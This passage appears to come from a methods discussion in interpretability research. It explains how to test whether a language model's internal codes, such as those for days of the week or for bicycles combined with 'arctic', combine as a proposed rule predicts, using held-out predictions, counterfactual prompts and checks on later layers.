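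If the code fails and someone proposes a better rule, researchers should treat that rule as a new hypothesis and test it on combinations that played no role in suggesting it. Rotation would be easy to test. Researchers have reason to expect it from the calendar, and they can see the circle in the codes for single days before combining them. They can determine the angle for each of the seven durations from one starting day. This uses seven of the 49 questions and leaves 42 predictions that could be wrong, whereas a rule with a separate adjustment for each question would leave none.

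A defender who explains a failed combination by the model's general knowledge should also be able to say what would happen without that knowledge. Suppose a model's code for bicycles fails to combine with "arctic" as predicted, and a defender attributes this to the model's knowledge about ice. If the prompt says that arctic bicycles run on heated indoor tracks, the model should no longer mention spiked tyres. If it still mentions them, knowledge about ice wasn't the reason.

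When the output for a new combination is wrong, researchers can also check whether the problem is in the later layers that read the code. If the activation is where the rule predicts, those layers are the likely problem. If the activation is somewhere else, as it was for the squares on the right, either the rule is wrong or the code was never as general as its label implied.
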